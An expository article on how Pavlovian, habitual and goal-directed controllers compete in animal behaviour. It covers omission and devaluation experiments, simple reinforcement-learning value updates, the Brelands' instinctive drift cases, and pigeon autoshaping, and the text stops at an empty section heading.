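# Competition among Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers in animal behavior

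## Three ways in which behavior is controlled

A controller is a process that learns from experience and favors certain actions, which may differ from those favored by other controllers in the same animal. Psychologists and neuroscientists commonly distinguish three. The Pavlovian controller produces inborn responses, such as approach or withdrawal, to whatever predicts a reward or a threat. The habitual controller repeats actions that have led to rewards before. The goal-directed controller selects actions by predicting their results and evaluating whether those results are worth having. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes the standard view, in which controllers continuously cooperate and compete. Much of the interest has been in the competition, because it could explain why animals sometimes act in ways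 that lose them rewards, as when pigeons peck a light even though pecking makes them lose food.

### One rat, three controllers

A hungry rat sits in a chamber with a lever, a lamp above the lever and a food tray beside it. The lamp comes on from time to time, and if the rat then presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray.

The Pavlovian controller learns that the light comes before food, but the response to the light is inborn. *Reframing dopamine* (2023) lists the usual responses as approach and engagement for signs of reward, and withdrawal and inhibition for signs of punishment. So when the lamp lights up, the rat may approach and paw at the lamp and lever, or it may hurry to the tray. It may happen to press the lever and get food, but it did not approach the lever for that purpose.

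Each time the animal presses while the lamp is on and receives a pellet, the habitual controller strengthens the tendency to press when the lamp next comes on. It stores only this tendency, not what the food was.

The goal-directed controller learns that pressing a lever puts a pellet in the tray and that going to the tray lets the animal eat it. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A rat that has just eaten its fill still knows that pressing the lever leads to food but doesn't want the food, so it should not press.

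Habitual and goal-directed control are both forms of instrumental control, meaning control of an action by its learned relation to reward. In the chamber just described, instrumental and Pavlovian control hardly ever conflict, because the lamp, lever and tray are all in one place. If the lamp were on the far wall, they would conflict, because approaching the light would take the rat away from the lever just when pressing it would produce food. Threats can produce the same kind of conflict. *Reframing dopamine* describes an animal that must act soon after a warning signal to avoid a punishment, but the signal makes it freeze.

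### Pavlovian and instrumental procedures

The words "Pavlovian" and "instrumental" also name two kinds of experiment, defined by what the experimenter arranges, regardless of how the animal interprets it. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, distinguish them by whether the outcome depends on what the animal does. In a Pavlovian procedure, a signal precedes an outcome that arrives regardless of the animal's behavior, whereas in an instrumental procedure the animal has to act to get the outcome.

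The rat above is in an instrumental procedure. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, ran a Pavlovian version with 48 rats. A lever slid out of the wall for eight seconds while a light above it flashed. Then the lever withdrew and a drop of sugar water appeared in a receptacle nearby. The rats did not have to do anything to get the sugar water, but many worked the lever while it was out, and all of them, to some degree, put their heads into the receptacle before the sugar water arrived. Researchers call the first behavior sign tracking and the second goal tracking.

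Dayan and colleagues observe that almost no experiment is purely Pavlovian or purely instrumental. In an instrumental procedure, the rat regularly sees the lever before it gets food, which is all that Pavlovian learning needs. In a Pavlovian procedure, the rat still has to walk to the tray to eat, so food regularly rewards the walk. Harris, Andrew and Kwok (2013) were concerned about this unintended reward in *Magazine approach during a signal for food depends on Pavlovian, not instrumental, conditioning* ("magazine" is the laboratory word for the tray). Even when a visit during the signal has no effect on the food, food arrives soon afterwards, and the rat might learn to visit the tray out of something like superstition.

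Watching a response is not enough to tell which controller produced it. When the light comes on and the rat walks to the tray, it could be showing an inborn approach to a place that predicts food. It could also be acting from a habit formed over many earlier walks that ended in food, or going because it is hungry and expects a pellet. Dolan and Dayan raise a similar doubt about the maze experiments that earlier psychologists used to argue that rats have mental maps, since some of the running may be Pavlovian approach. To identify the controller, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the behavior changes too.

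### Making the response cancel the reward

One change is to use an omission schedule, in which food follows the signal unless the rat makes a particular response. Because that response never earns food, reward cannot be maintaining it. If the rat still makes it more often than normal, the remaining explanation is the link between signal and food, which persists because the rat sometimes doesn't respond and food then follows the signal.

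Harris and colleagues trained sixteen rats for 28 days on a schedule in which visiting the food tray cancelled the food due on that trial. They used several signals, with food due at a different rate for each. For the signal with the highest rate, food was due on every trial, but the rats received it on only 45 percent of trials because their visits cancelled the rest. They kept visiting the tray more during the signals than between them.

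The schedule did have some effect. In a further experiment, two signals led to food in exactly the same sequence, but only one carried the omission rule, and the rats visited the tray less during that one. Ordinary tray visits might be partly instrumental, with omission removing the instrumental part, or omission might teach the rat to do something else that interferes with visiting. To test these explanations, Harris and colleagues used a sound that was sometimes accompanied by a light. Rats learned to visit less on omission trials when the light marked those trials, but when it marked the trials without the omission rule, they never learned to tell the two apart. The light helped only when it signaled a reason to hold back, which fits the second explanation better and suggests that tray visits are largely or entirely Pavlovian. The weakening of a response under omission therefore does not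 show that the response was instrumental.

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2019) describes an experiment by Hershberger that used a physical form of omission rule, in which a food cup moved away whenever a chick approached. Newborn chicks struggled to learn that they had to walk away from the cup to reach it.

Habit researchers instead use omission to distinguish two kinds of instrumental control, goal-directed and habitual, by how quickly the behavior stops. In *Lesion of striatal patches disrupts habitual behaviors and increases behavioral variability* (2020), mice that had learned to press a lever for reward then had to go 20 seconds without pressing to get it, and each press restarted the 20 seconds. Goal-directed pressing should stop as soon as the mouse has learned the new rule, whereas habitual pressing should fade gradually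 as presses go unrewarded.

### Making the reward worthless

The other change keeps the rule the same but makes the reward less valuable. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes this test, called outcome devaluation, in three phases. First, the rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, it eats the food and is injected with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. (Letting the rat eat its fill also works.) Finally, the rat returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food.

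The test is run without pellets so that the count of presses doesn't mix old learning with new. If pellets came, the rat would learn press by press that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without them, it can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Goal-directed pressing therefore drops at once, while habitual pressing continues because the second phase didn't change the tendency to press. Rats show both patterns, depending largely on how long they have trained.

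Lever pressing fades anyway when no food comes, so the test needs a comparison. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes of access to the flavor it had worked for and once after the same access to a different flavor. Fullness alone should reduce pressing both times, so only a mouse that had linked the lever with the flavor it worked for should press less after that flavor than after the other.

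Dolan and Dayan describe a companion test in which the food keeps its value but becomes equally available whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

How the Pavlovian controller should respond to devaluation is less clear, because it depends on whether the signal has come to predict a particular food or just something good, and the evidence is mixed. When Morrison and colleagues made rats ill after they drank the sugar water, the rats visited the receptacle less but approached the lever as much as before. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, describe the same split in other recent work. Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*, used a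 harsher treatment, in which rats ate pellets in the test chamber and then fell ill, usually four or five times, until they refused the pellets. Approach to both the receptacle and the lever then declined. The rats in the earlier Morrison study had drunk the sugar water in their home cages and fallen ill from it only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to differences in where and how thoroughly the experimenters devalued the reward.

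| Controller | The response cancels the reward (omission) | The reward has lost its value (devaluation, tested without food) |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian | Response continues, often at a lower rate, while food still follows the signal on some trials | Unsettled: tray visits usually fall; approach to the signal persists in some experiments and falls in others |
| Habitual | Response continues at first, then fades as it goes unrewarded | Response continues |
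| Goal-directed | Response stops once the animal has learned the new rule | Response falls at once |

Devaluing the reward is not enough to distinguish a habit from Pavlovian approach to a signal, because either behavior may persist afterward. An omission test, in which responding cancels the reward, can distinguish them if it includes enough trials for a habit to fade.

### Storing a value or computing it

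Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from rewards, offers an account of what might go on inside each controller. Its central quantity is value, the amount of reward to expect from a situation or an action. A learner starts with a guess, V, sees the reward r that actually arrives, and corrects the guess by a fraction of the difference:

V ← V + η(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and η (eta), a fraction between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Dayan and colleagues use this update for the value of a signal and note that it is a simple case of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a 1972 theory of Pavlovian learning.

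Suppose a light is new to the rat, so V = 0, with η = 0.2 and a pellet worth 1. On the first trial a pellet follows the light, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and V rises to 0.2. On the second trial a pellet follows again, but the error is now only 0.8, so V rises by 0.16 to 0.36. On the third trial no pellet follows, so the error is 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 and V drops by 0.072 to 0.288. Over many trials V settles around the share of trials that end in food.

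The same arithmetic shows why omission works as a test. For the rats that got food on 45 percent of trials, the value of the signal would stay near 0.45. The value of visiting the tray during the signal, updated only on trials with a visit, would fall toward zero because food never follows such a visit. The visits can therefore continue indefinitely only if they depend on the signal's value rather than on their own.

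To get food, the learner must press a lever and then visit a tray. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, compare two ways to value the press. The first uses a map of the task. From the start, a press leads to "food delivered" and a visit to the tray leads to nothing. From "food delivered", a visit leads to food, worth 1, and another press leads to nothing. The learner follows the branches to the food and gives the first press a value of 1. The second way is to store a single number for each action in each situation, such as 1 for pressing at the start and 0 for visiting the tray at the start. This number, called a cached value, records how much reward the action has led to, but not which reward it was.

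The update for stored values needs a small addition, because the press itself brings no food. As Drummond and Niv explain, the learner counts the immediate reward plus the stored value of the situation that comes next. Value therefore spreads backward from the food over successive runs. With η = 0.2 again, the first successful run raises only the value of visiting the tray after a delivery, to 0.2. On the second run, the press leads to a situation now worth 0.2, so the value of the press rises to 0.04.

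The two methods give the same value for the press until the rat falls ill. The value of the food at the end of the map then drops from 1 to 0, and the next time the learner works through the map, the value of the press is also 0, without any new presses. The stored number is still 1, because the learner kept no record of which part of it came from the food. The learner has to press, visit the tray and taste the food before any stored number changes, and the decrease then spreads backward as slowly as the original increase did. But a stored number is quick to use, while following every branch of a large map takes time and memory.

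### Behavior and mechanism

Model-based learning computes values from a learned map of consequences, while model-free learning stores values directly. Daw and colleagues proposed that goal-directed action comes from the first and habit from the second, and this matches the devaluation results closely enough that many writers now treat the terms as synonyms. But goal-directed action and habit are defined by behavior. A goal-directed action changes at once when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the action, and a habit is a learned action that continues when its outcome has lost value. An experimenter can establish either by counting lever presses, whereas model-based and model-free learning are hypotheses about how the brain arrives at values.

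*Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) questions whether model-free and habitual mean the same thing, because a model-free learner does adjust to a devalued reward once it experiences it, only more slowly than a model-based learner. Model-free and model-based algorithms are also not the only possibilities. Drummond and Niv suggest that an animal with very little experience of a task might recall one occasion that went well and repeat what it did then.

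Habits are also difficult to identify from behavior. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers can confirm goal-directed control by a positive result, a drop in responding after devaluation, but have no comparable criterion for habit. A rat that keeps pressing after devaluation has failed a test of goal-directed control, which is weaker evidence of habit than passing a test of habit would be. To address this, they trained rats on two signals, each calling for a different response to earn the same food, and checked whether each response persisted after devaluation and stayed under the control of its own signal. The rats' responses met both criteria.

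## Trained animals that returned to instinct, 1961–1982

Experimenters use omission and devaluation to set controllers against each other, but the same kind of conflict can also arise by accident. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described pigs that had learned to carry coins to a piggy bank for food but later pushed the coins along the ground with their snouts instead of delivering them. The Brelands, who trained animals for a living, had not set out to study this behavior, which was ruining a show.

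### Three assumptions and 6,000 animals

Keller and Marian Breland had been graduate students of B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist of the time. Behaviorists explained an animal's behavior by what had followed its past actions, and many of them disliked the word "instinct". Their main tool was operant conditioning, or training by an instrumental procedure.

The Brelands later named three assumptions that they thought behaviorists had tacitly made: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that species differ so little that the white rat can stand in for other animals, and that an animal can learn any response to any signal about equally easily. A trainer who believed all this would expect to be able to teach any action with any prop, and would expect the action to last as long as food kept following it.

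The Brelands trained animals successfully for years. According to CattleDog Publishing, which reprints their 1961 paper with a short history of the business, they opened Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947 to demonstrate a better, more scientific way to train animals. By 1961 they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos, porpoises and whales, for zoos, department stores, trade fairs and television commercials. This record makes it unlikely that bad training caused their failures.

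### What the animals did

The pigs had to pick up large wooden coins, carry them several feet and drop them into the bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig would run to each coin and carry it back quickly. Over weeks or months, in one pig after another, the trips back became slower. The pig might still hurry to the next coin, but on the way to the bank it would drop the coin, root it along, toss it in the air and drop it again. In the end it needed about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day. The Brelands first thought the pig was not hungry enough, but when they made it much hungrier, the rooting still got worse.

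The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins into a 5-inch metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but when they added the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it in. When they then required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing increased although it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

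One chicken show used plastic capsules with toys inside. The chicken pulled a loop, a capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide, and the chicken pecked it once or twice to knock it off the end to the spectator, then got food. About 20 percent of the chickens failed. They grabbed the capsules, dragged them back into the cage and pounded them on the floor, and some did so with more than half of their capsules. The problem almost always began only when the capsules started rolling, after earlier training in which they lay still.

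The Brelands trained other chickens to play baseball. The chicken pulled a loop that swung a small bat, and if the ball reached the back fence, food arrived at the far end of a 4-foot cage. During training, the cage kept the chickens away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, even though they had never received food for chasing it.

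The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before food came, but more than half of the birds scratched at the platform while they waited, and they scratched more persistently when the wait was longer. The Brelands turned this failure into a successful act by adding a loop that started a four-note tune. To the public, the chicken seemed to switch on a jukebox and dance. The bird scratched about twice a second for 15 seconds, and in a working day of about three hours it might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches.

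The pigs show most clearly why this was a problem for behaviorists. They got worse with practice and lost food as a result, and making them hungrier, which should have made them work harder, did not help. The other cases share only some of these features. The dancing chickens wasted effort but lost no food, and the baseball chickens misbehaved as soon as they could reach the ball, without a gradual decline.

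The paper's evidence has obvious gaps. The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from a great many failures, and they give failure rates only for chickens. They also had no comparison animals, so a reader can't tell whether a pig would root a coin that had never led to food, or whether the rooting depended on the number of coins, the distance or the length of training.

### Accidental reward

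Skinner already had an explanation for useless behavior. In a 1948 experiment, he gave hungry pigeons access to food for 5 seconds every 15 seconds, whatever they did, and nearly every bird developed some ritual, which he called superstition. He reasoned that food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived, making the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the behavior again.

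The Brelands accepted that accidental reinforcement might explain the dancing chicken, because food came after every bout of scratching, but it does not explain the other cases. A chicken that dragged a capsule into its cage got no reward for it. A pig that rooted its coin did get food eventually, but carrying the coin straight to the bank brought food sooner, so reward should have favored carrying. Accidentally reinforced habits should also differ from animal to animal, but pig after pig took up rooting.

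In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded what the pigeons did from second to second. Four of their six birds got food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. During the first few sessions, three of these four mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, so this was also what they were most often doing when food came. They then abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall around the feeder, although by Skinner's reasoning keeping their heads in the opening should have become their ritual. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in an earlier session. Once a bird had started to peck just before food, it continued to do so for the rest of the experiment, another 45 to 140 sessions.

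The birds also turned in circles and flapped their wings, but mostly soon after eating, well before the next food arrived. Accidental reward could hardly have strengthened these activities, since they rarely coincided with food. Yet Skinner may have included some of them in the rituals he described. Staddon and Simmelhag compared his explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for color, then crediting "accidental selection" for the white mice that result. They argued that if the experimenter isn't rewarding any particular behavior, the behavior that appears must depend more on the animal than on the reward.

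Accidental reinforcement may not be needed to explain even the Brelands' dancing chicken. Pigeons in the experiments of Timberlake and Lucas (1985) mainly pressed against the wall and bobbed their heads. Timberlake (2001), in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*, adds that ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, also direct their "superstitions" at the wall, while chickens scratch and peck the floor. If each species has its own way of waiting for food, the Brelands' chickens scratched because that is how chickens wait for food.

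### Instinct against learning

The Brelands' own explanation was that each animal had drifted toward something its species does instinctively to get food. Chickens scratch the ground before eating and hammer at seed pods and insects. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and wash things, which may, for example, take the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands named the process instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". They expected it wherever an animal has a strong instinctive behavior close to the response the trainer wants, even if the animal loses its reward by drifting.

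The Brelands' explanation accounts for the form of the misbehavior, which accidental reward does not, but it explains the timing less well. If the instinct to root is stronger than the training to carry, a pig should root from the start, yet pigs carried coins well for weeks. Something must have changed during training, but the Brelands do not say what, nor do they say why 80 percent of the chickens coped with the capsules. The explanation also risks circularity, because the main evidence that an instinct was stronger than the training is that the animal reverted to it.

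Some behaviorists took the paper as a rejection of operant conditioning. In a 2001 interview quoted by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland said Skinner had at first taken it that way too. She said the paper meant only that people had forgotten how to look at other animals and see what they do. The business kept using its methods, and over 47 years it trained more than 15,000 animals.

### A coin that predicts food

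Pavlovian learning changes a pig's response to coins during training. The pig handles coins shortly before eating each time it delivers them for food, so it learns that coins predict food. Its Pavlovian controller then produces food-getting responses to the coin, such as rooting, but the task requires the pig to carry the coin to the bank and let go of it. Psychologists use the term "stimulus substitution" for this transfer of a response from food to its signal, and Staddon and Simmelhag applied the idea to the Brelands' cases.

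The Pavlovian account explains why the interfering behavior starts late. A coin cannot predict food until the pig has learned to earn food with coins, so the trained action has to come first. Each successful delivery then strengthens the response that will later interfere with it. The account also fits the baseball chickens. They had seen the ball move before many of their meals, but the cage had kept them from pecking it. When the cage was gone, they pecked the ball. They didn't need a reward for this, just as pigeons will peck a light even though pecking cancels their food.

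This account also makes the effect of hunger less puzzling. A hungrier pig has more reason to deliver the coin, but it may also respond more strongly to a sign of food, so hunger doesn't necessarily favor carrying over rooting.

Stimulus substitution implies that misbehavior can disrupt the trained response only so far. If a pig stopped delivering coins altogether, the coins would no longer lead to food, and rooting should weaken until deliveries picked up again. Staddon and Simmelhag expected this kind of balance, with the response that interferes with getting food becoming less frequent but not disappearing. The pigs are consistent with this, since they became very slow but kept delivering coins. The raccoon is harder to explain because its rubbing kept increasing while the rubbing went unrewarded, although the Brelands do not say how often the raccoon still got food.

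The length of the delay is a difficulty as well. Staddon and Simmelhag note that pigeons usually begin to peck a light after fewer than a hundred pairings with food. A working pig would presumably have passed that number long before the weeks or months were up. (Later modelers proposed that drift also depends on habit taking over from goal-directed control.)

The dancing chicken's scratching can't be a response to food that has been transferred to a signal, because chickens peck food rather than scratch it. Staddon and Simmelhag loosened the principle to account for this. They suggested that whatever best predicts food puts the animal in a state in which food-related behavior in general becomes likely, and that the surroundings determine which behavior appears, so a chicken pecks when there is a ball in front of it and scratches when it is on a bare platform.

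They did not, however, believe in a separate Pavlovian process. In their scheme, one set of principles generates behavior and another eliminates behavior that goes unrewarded, and they wrote that the division between Pavlovian and instrumental learning had no basis in fact. One can accept their explanation of the pigs without this conclusion, but they should not count as early supporters of a Pavlovian controller.

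### Rats with ball bearings

In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes and colleagues (1978) produced the problem in the laboratory by training rats to get ball bearings and drop them into a hole for food or water. Many rats were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first. In four experiments with the same rats, deliveries tended to take longer when the reward was food than when it was water, and longer still with nylon balls. A final experiment with new rats gave similar results.

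The Brelands had no control like the comparison with water. Only the reward changes, while the ball and the required action stay the same, so clumsiness or a general liking for ball bearings would not explain the difference. Pavlovian learning would explain it, because rats chew food but not water, and a rat can't drop a ball while chewing it. Davey and colleagues (1982), in *Topography of signal-centered behavior in the rat*, likewise found more pawing and biting in hungry rats when the reward was food pellets. The nylon balls were presumably easier to chew than the metal ones. Boakes and colleagues concluded that the relation between the ball and the reward was competing with the relation between the action and the reward for control of the rat's behavior.

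They varied hunger and thirst, both by depriving the rats for longer and by feeding them beforehand, and found no effect on delivery times, although other measures of performance changed. Greater hunger neither reduced nor worsened misbehavior in the rats, whereas the Brelands had said it made misbehavior worse. The rat result deserves more weight, because the Brelands' claim rests on a few animals and no measurements at fixed levels of hunger.

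In *Stimulus and response contingencies in the misbehavior of rats*, Timberlake, Wahl and King (1982) also used ball bearings, which rolled past the rat and predicted food. Timberlake and Washburne (1989) summarize this and related experiments in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*. Rats that had never met live prey chased the bearing, seized it, carried it off, bit it and turned it over in their forepaws, much as rats do with insects. Timberlake and Washburne also cite a 1988 experiment in which rats that had been poisoned earlier stopped eating but still attacked the bearing. Morrison and colleagues similarly found that animals kept approaching the lever after devaluation.

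### Feeding as a system

Laboratory rats do not have to hunt their food pellets, so a rat that chases a ball bearing is doing more than treating it as a pellet. William Timberlake explained the chasing by how evolution has organized feeding in each species. Arnet (2019), in *William Timberlake*, traces this idea to behaviorism, in which Timberlake had trained, and to ethology, the biological study of animal behavior. From ethology he borrowed the view of an animal as a complex system organized in levels.

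On this behavior-systems view, an animal arrives at the laboratory with a feeding system that already includes a sensitivity to certain stimuli, ready-made movements and a sequence of search states. In general search, the animal looks for food at a distance. In focal search, it looks for food close by, and then it handles and eats what it has found. After eating, it searches the same small area again. Each state has its own movements. An animal's response to a signal therefore depends on what the signal resembles and how near food seems, as well as on whether the signal predicts food.

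The capsule chickens' behavior fits this view better than it fits simple stimulus substitution. Capsules led to food whether they lay still or rolled, but most of the misbehavior began when they rolled. A small object is more like an insect when it moves, and the Brelands compared the pounding to the way chickens kill insects.

Timberlake and Washburne tested the idea on seven rodent species, using field reports to rank them by how much animal food each eats in the wild. They took six animals of each species, almost none of which had met prey before, and dropped a live cricket into each animal's cage. All the grasshopper mice, the most carnivorous species, killed the cricket and were eating it within 9 seconds on average. Only a third of the Mongolian gerbils killed theirs. None of the cotton rats did, and no field report had described cotton rats catching moving prey.

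Four new animals of each species then encountered ten rolling ball bearings a day. In some sessions the bearing came alone, in others a food pellet followed it, and in others the animal had to touch the bearing to get food. Members of the more carnivorous species approached and touched the bearing more often, and when they touched it, they were more likely to use their mouths. Many species also handled the bearing much as they had handled crickets.

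The sessions without food are the best test of the competing explanations. Even without food, the more carnivorous species approached the bearing more, with a correlation of 0.88 between the rankings for carnivory and approach, so some of the bearing's attraction did not come from predicting food. But the field reports on the California mouse were sparse, and if it ranks fourth in carnivory instead of second, the correlation falls to 0.71, which is not statistically significant for seven species. Three of the seven also belong to a single genus, so they are not really independent cases.

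Timberlake attributed the trained action, as well as the instinctive behavior, to the feeding system, so his view is an alternative to competition between a Pavlovian and an instrumental controller. When he tried to build levers for rats from scratch, the rats nosed under them, chewed them, and tugged and shook them. He thought the neat press of the standard laboratory rat was partly the result of experimenters adjusting the lever until they got it. The behavior-systems view predicts well what an animal will do to a coin or a ball, but it is less specific about when that behavior will displace the trained action, which an account of competing controllers has to explain.

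Boakes and colleagues could not explain why earlier researchers who trained animals with tokens had not reported misbehavior. Timberlake answered that misbehavior is "more the rule than the exception" when someone trains a new action or a new species, and that experimenters usually change the apparatus until it stops. Skinner had done this in the 1930s, when he trained a rat named Pliny to drop a marble into a hole. Pliny kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back out, so Skinner built a chimney around the hole.

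## Pigeons that peck although pecking costs them food, 1968–2006

Behaviorists could more easily dismiss the Brelands' pigs and raccoons, as unusual animals doing unusual jobs, than a pigeon pecking a key (a small disk on the chamber wall that the experimenter can light up). Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, point out that Skinner and his associates built the science of operant behavior mainly on lever pressing in rats and key pecking in pigeons. Both responses turned out to occur without operant training.

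### Pecking that nobody taught

Experimenters in the 1960s normally taught pigeons to peck by shaping, which means rewarding a bird first for turning toward the key, then for moving closer, and finally only for a peck. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins skipped the shaping. They lit the key for several seconds and then gave the pigeon grain from a feeder below it, whatever the pigeon had done. Each bird went through two sessions of 80 trials. By Lewon and Domjan's count, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called the effect autoshaping, and the name now covers any pecking at or contact with a signal that develops merely because food follows the signal.

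Accidental reward, Skinner's explanation for useless rituals, can't explain a pigeon's first peck, because grain can't strengthen a peck that the bird has not yet made. Brown and Jenkins therefore concentrated on the first peck and compared different arrangements of light and grain. Birds that got the grain before the light, or got light and grain separately, did not reliably peck, which is what we would expect if the birds were learning that the light predicts grain.

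This argument doesn't cover later pecks, which might be ordinary rewarded responses because grain arrived soon after earlier ones. Even the first peck could result from accidental reward, if grain happened to follow a glance at the key and later a step toward it. Ruling out reward as the explanation requires an omission schedule.

### Four experiments with an omission rule

The method came from work on salivation in dogs. Sheffield withheld the food on any trial in which the dog salivated at the signal, and a dog named Vicki went on salivating through 800 trials under this rule. Few behaviorists would have expected a dog to hold back its saliva to get food, but pecking was thought to depend on its consequences.

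In 1969 Williams and Williams applied the rule to pigeons. They lit the key for 6 seconds, then delivered grain if the pigeon had not pecked it. A peck turned the light off at once and ended the trial without grain. Psychologists call continued pecking under this rule negative automaintenance, "negative" because pecking makes food less likely.

Ten of the birds were under the omission rule from their first pairing of light and grain. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten began to peck and nine kept pecking, though some pecked far more than others. Williams and Williams switched other birds to the omission rule after first giving them grain for pecking. These birds pecked slightly less than before but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

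A pigeon that pecks gets no grain on that trial, so the share of trials with a peck is also the share of food lost. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, compared the Williams and Williams birds with four new ones. The new bird that pecked least did so on 47 percent of trials. Persistent pecking was common, but ten of the thirteen earlier birds had pecked on a smaller share of trials than that, so they still collected more than half of their grain. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) note in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that one bird kept over 90 percent.

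The second of the four experiments controlled for two other explanations, that the birds were generalizing from other pecking and that they pecked to make the light change. In the third, Williams and Williams added a second key that had no effect on the grain, and birds that could not stop pecking shifted to it. They switched the roles of the two keys several times without warning, so a bird could not avoid losing grain just by preferring one key.

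The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit both during and between trials. Lesaint and colleagues, who later reproduced these experiments in a computer model, assumed that a constant light loses some of its attraction because it is a poor guide to when grain will come. If they are right, a harmless key draws pecks away from the key that loses the bird food when pecked because it also predicts food, and not only because it gives a restless bird something to hit.

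### Why the result was hard to absorb

On the behaviorist view of action, the omission rule should eliminate pecking within a few hundred trials. Pecking never brings grain, but nearly anything else the bird does while the key is lit, such as standing still or waiting at the feeder, does. Accidental reward can't sustain the pecking either, because after a peck the next grain comes only when the bird completes a later trial without pecking.

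Staddon and Simmelhag listed autoshaping, automaintenance and instinctive drift as recent anomalies in research on learning. The pigeon experiments were stronger evidence than the reports of instinctive drift, because anyone with a standard pigeon chamber could repeat them, count the pecks and add any comparison that seemed to be missing.

An experiment with newly hatched chicks makes it unlikely that adult pigeons peck the key out of a habit formed by thousands of rewarded pecks at food. The experimenters force-fed the chicks from hatching, so the chicks never approached or touched food or water for themselves. They then lit a key before giving each chick food, water or sand, again by force, and used an omission rule. The chicks approached the key if it signaled food or water, and made feeding movements at it for food and drinking movements for water. They did not do this for sand. Because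 the chicks had never fed or drunk for themselves, they could not have learned these movements from the reward of eating or drinking.

### What the birds learn about the cost

Results with the harmless key had already suggested that pigeons are sensitive to losing food by pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) examined this by comparing how each bird responded on trials with a red key, when a peck cancelled the grain, and on trials with a white key, when pecking had no effect on the grain.

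Schwartz and Williams gave grain on white trials only as often as the bird had obtained it on red trials, so the two colors predicted food about equally well but differed in the effect of a peck. Because pecking at red lost the bird grain, red would otherwise have come to predict less food than white, and the bird might have pecked more at white for that reason alone.

All eight pigeons pecked substantially more at the white key. On occasional trials with both keys lit, they preferred the white one. When the experimenters reversed the colors, the birds' behavior shifted too.

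A controller that responded only to how well a light predicts food would have treated the colors alike. The pigeons must therefore have learned something about what pecking does, though not enough to stop. This fits a competition between a Pavlovian tendency to peck and instrumental learning to hold back. But grain on red trials always followed something other than a peck, so the pigeons may instead have learned some other response that interfered with pecking, as Harris and colleagues' rats seem to have done.

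Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. Under the omission rule, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks were generally two to five times as long when pigeons earned grain in the usual way, either after a set number of pecks or for the first peck after a set time. A bird's first pecks at the key were short under every procedure. Making grain depend on pecking changed how often the birds made long pecks, but not how often they made short ones.

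Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and become more frequent simply because food is arriving, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. Short pecks would then be Pavlovian and long ones instrumental, and a peck's duration might be enough to tell which controller had produced it.

The finding is a little hard to reconcile with the results from the red and white keys. If pecks under omission are nearly all short, and consequences have no effect on short pecks, it is unclear why the birds pecked less at red than at white. The white key may have drawn both kinds, short pecks because it predicted grain and long ones because grain sometimes happened to follow them, while the red key drew only short ones. Measuring the duration of pecks at each color would show whether this is right.

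Schwartz (1973), in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance*, gave pigeons a reason to peck. A lit key came before either food or an electric shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. When the shock was strong the pigeons did not peck, and when it was weak they pecked on about half of the trials. Once different colors marked the two kinds of trial, the pigeons pecked on food trials, which lost them the food, and did not peck on shock trials, where a peck would have prevented the shock. If consequences governed pecking, the pattern should have been the reverse. The result makes sense if pecking is part of a pigeon's inborn response to signs of food but not to signs of danger.

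### A hidden reward?

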